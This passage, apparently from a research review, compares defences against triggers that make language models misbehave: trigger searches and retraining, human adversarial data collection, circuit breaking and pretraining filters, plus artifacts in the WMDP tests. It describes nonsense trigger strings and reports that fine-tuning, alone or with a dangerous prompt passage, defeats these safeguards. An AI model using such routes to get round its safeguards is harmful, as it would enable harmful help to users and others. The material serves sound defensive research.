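Arockiaraj and colleagues take their result as a sign that the weakness lay in the dataset and not in the model. Their reasoning follows a 2019 study, *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, which trained models on a few examples of the kind they failed on. According to their summary of the study, these examples fixed failures on negation and word overlap, made little difference to spelling errors, and helped with numerical reasoning but reduced accuracy on the original data. If a few examples fix a failure, the original dataset probably lacked them. But new data can also make up for a bad tendency in the learning algorithm, so a successful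 fix doesn't show where the fault lay. In Arockiaraj and colleagues' own work, a hundred rounds of examples fixed only about half of the failures.

The time this defence takes depends mainly on the search for triggers. A round took about a minute for the small review classifier. Meade and colleagues allowed up to 24 hours for each search on a chat model, and a hundred rounds of that length would take more than three months, not counting retraining. Defenders can save time by collecting a list of triggers once, as Zhao and colleagues did for the model that grades answers, but this gives less protection against triggers not on the list.

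### People who try to fool the model

People can also write the attacks, through adversarial data collection. They write examples that the current model gets wrong, developers retrain the model on these examples, and the writers then try to fool the new version. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2022) ran 20 rounds of this process for inference questions about a small set of paragraphs. Models trained on these examples made 26% fewer errors on an expert-written test than models trained on examples that people wrote without trying to fool a model.

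The adversarial examples were also more varied and contained fewer artifacts. This is unsurprising, because a writer who relies on "nobody" to signal a contradiction will not fool a model that has already learned that association. The process therefore discourages the habits that gave SNLI its one-word triggers, without anyone having to list those habits first.

People write sentences that make sense, so this method should help most with failures that ordinary users might run into. It is less likely to produce nonsense triggers such as "zoning tapping fiennes", which an automatic search is better at finding. A developer who wants both a low trigger rate and protection against attackers therefore has reason to use both. The small set of paragraphs is a limitation, since 20 rounds on every subject that users raise would require an enormous amount of writing.

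### Changing the algorithm instead

Developers could also leave the data alone and change how the model learns or produces text. Rogers discussed proposals to keep hate speech in the training data so that a model can learn to recognise it and avoid producing it. The markers that Maini and colleagues put on unsafe passages are a recent version of this idea. A model that has learned to predict the markers can generate text that makes them less likely to appear.

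O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with later safeguards, including circuit breaking. This method trains small additions to the network so that harmful text no longer produces its usual pattern of activity inside the model, while harmless text still does. A stronger version also disturbs that activity during training in ways chosen to bring out harmful behaviour, and trains the model to resist. This resembles training on triggers, but the attacks change the activity directly, so nobody has to find a string of words for each one.

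Circuit breaking stopped models from using a dangerous passage in the prompt, and it defended the two small models from the *Safety Pretraining* project against requests for harmful help. Filtering did badly at both. But further fine-tuning, even on ordinary encyclopedia text, soon undid circuit breaking, while the effects of filtering lasted. Models with both defences resisted the widest range of attacks, although fine-tuning combined with a passage in the prompt still defeated them. There is therefore better evidence for circuit breaking than for filtering as a defence against triggers that make a model comply with harmful requests.

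Rogers responded to the general argument for algorithms by saying that algorithms would need much of the same data work. To check whether an algorithm has removed a behaviour, somebody must define the behaviour, build a test for it and make sure the test doesn't overlap with the training data. Ideally, they would also check how much relevant material the training data contain. She considered this a large part of the work of designing a training dataset.

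The experiments with circuit breaking and filtering support her claim. Both methods needed collections of harmful and harmless text and a test of dangerous knowledge. The WMDP collections and tests had cost more than $200,000 to make. Even so, O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer on the biology test scored 46%, nearly twice the score expected from guessing. Three language models all answered 405 of the 1,273 items correctly without seeing the questions. The researchers had to remove the items with these artifacts before they could tell what any of their models knew.
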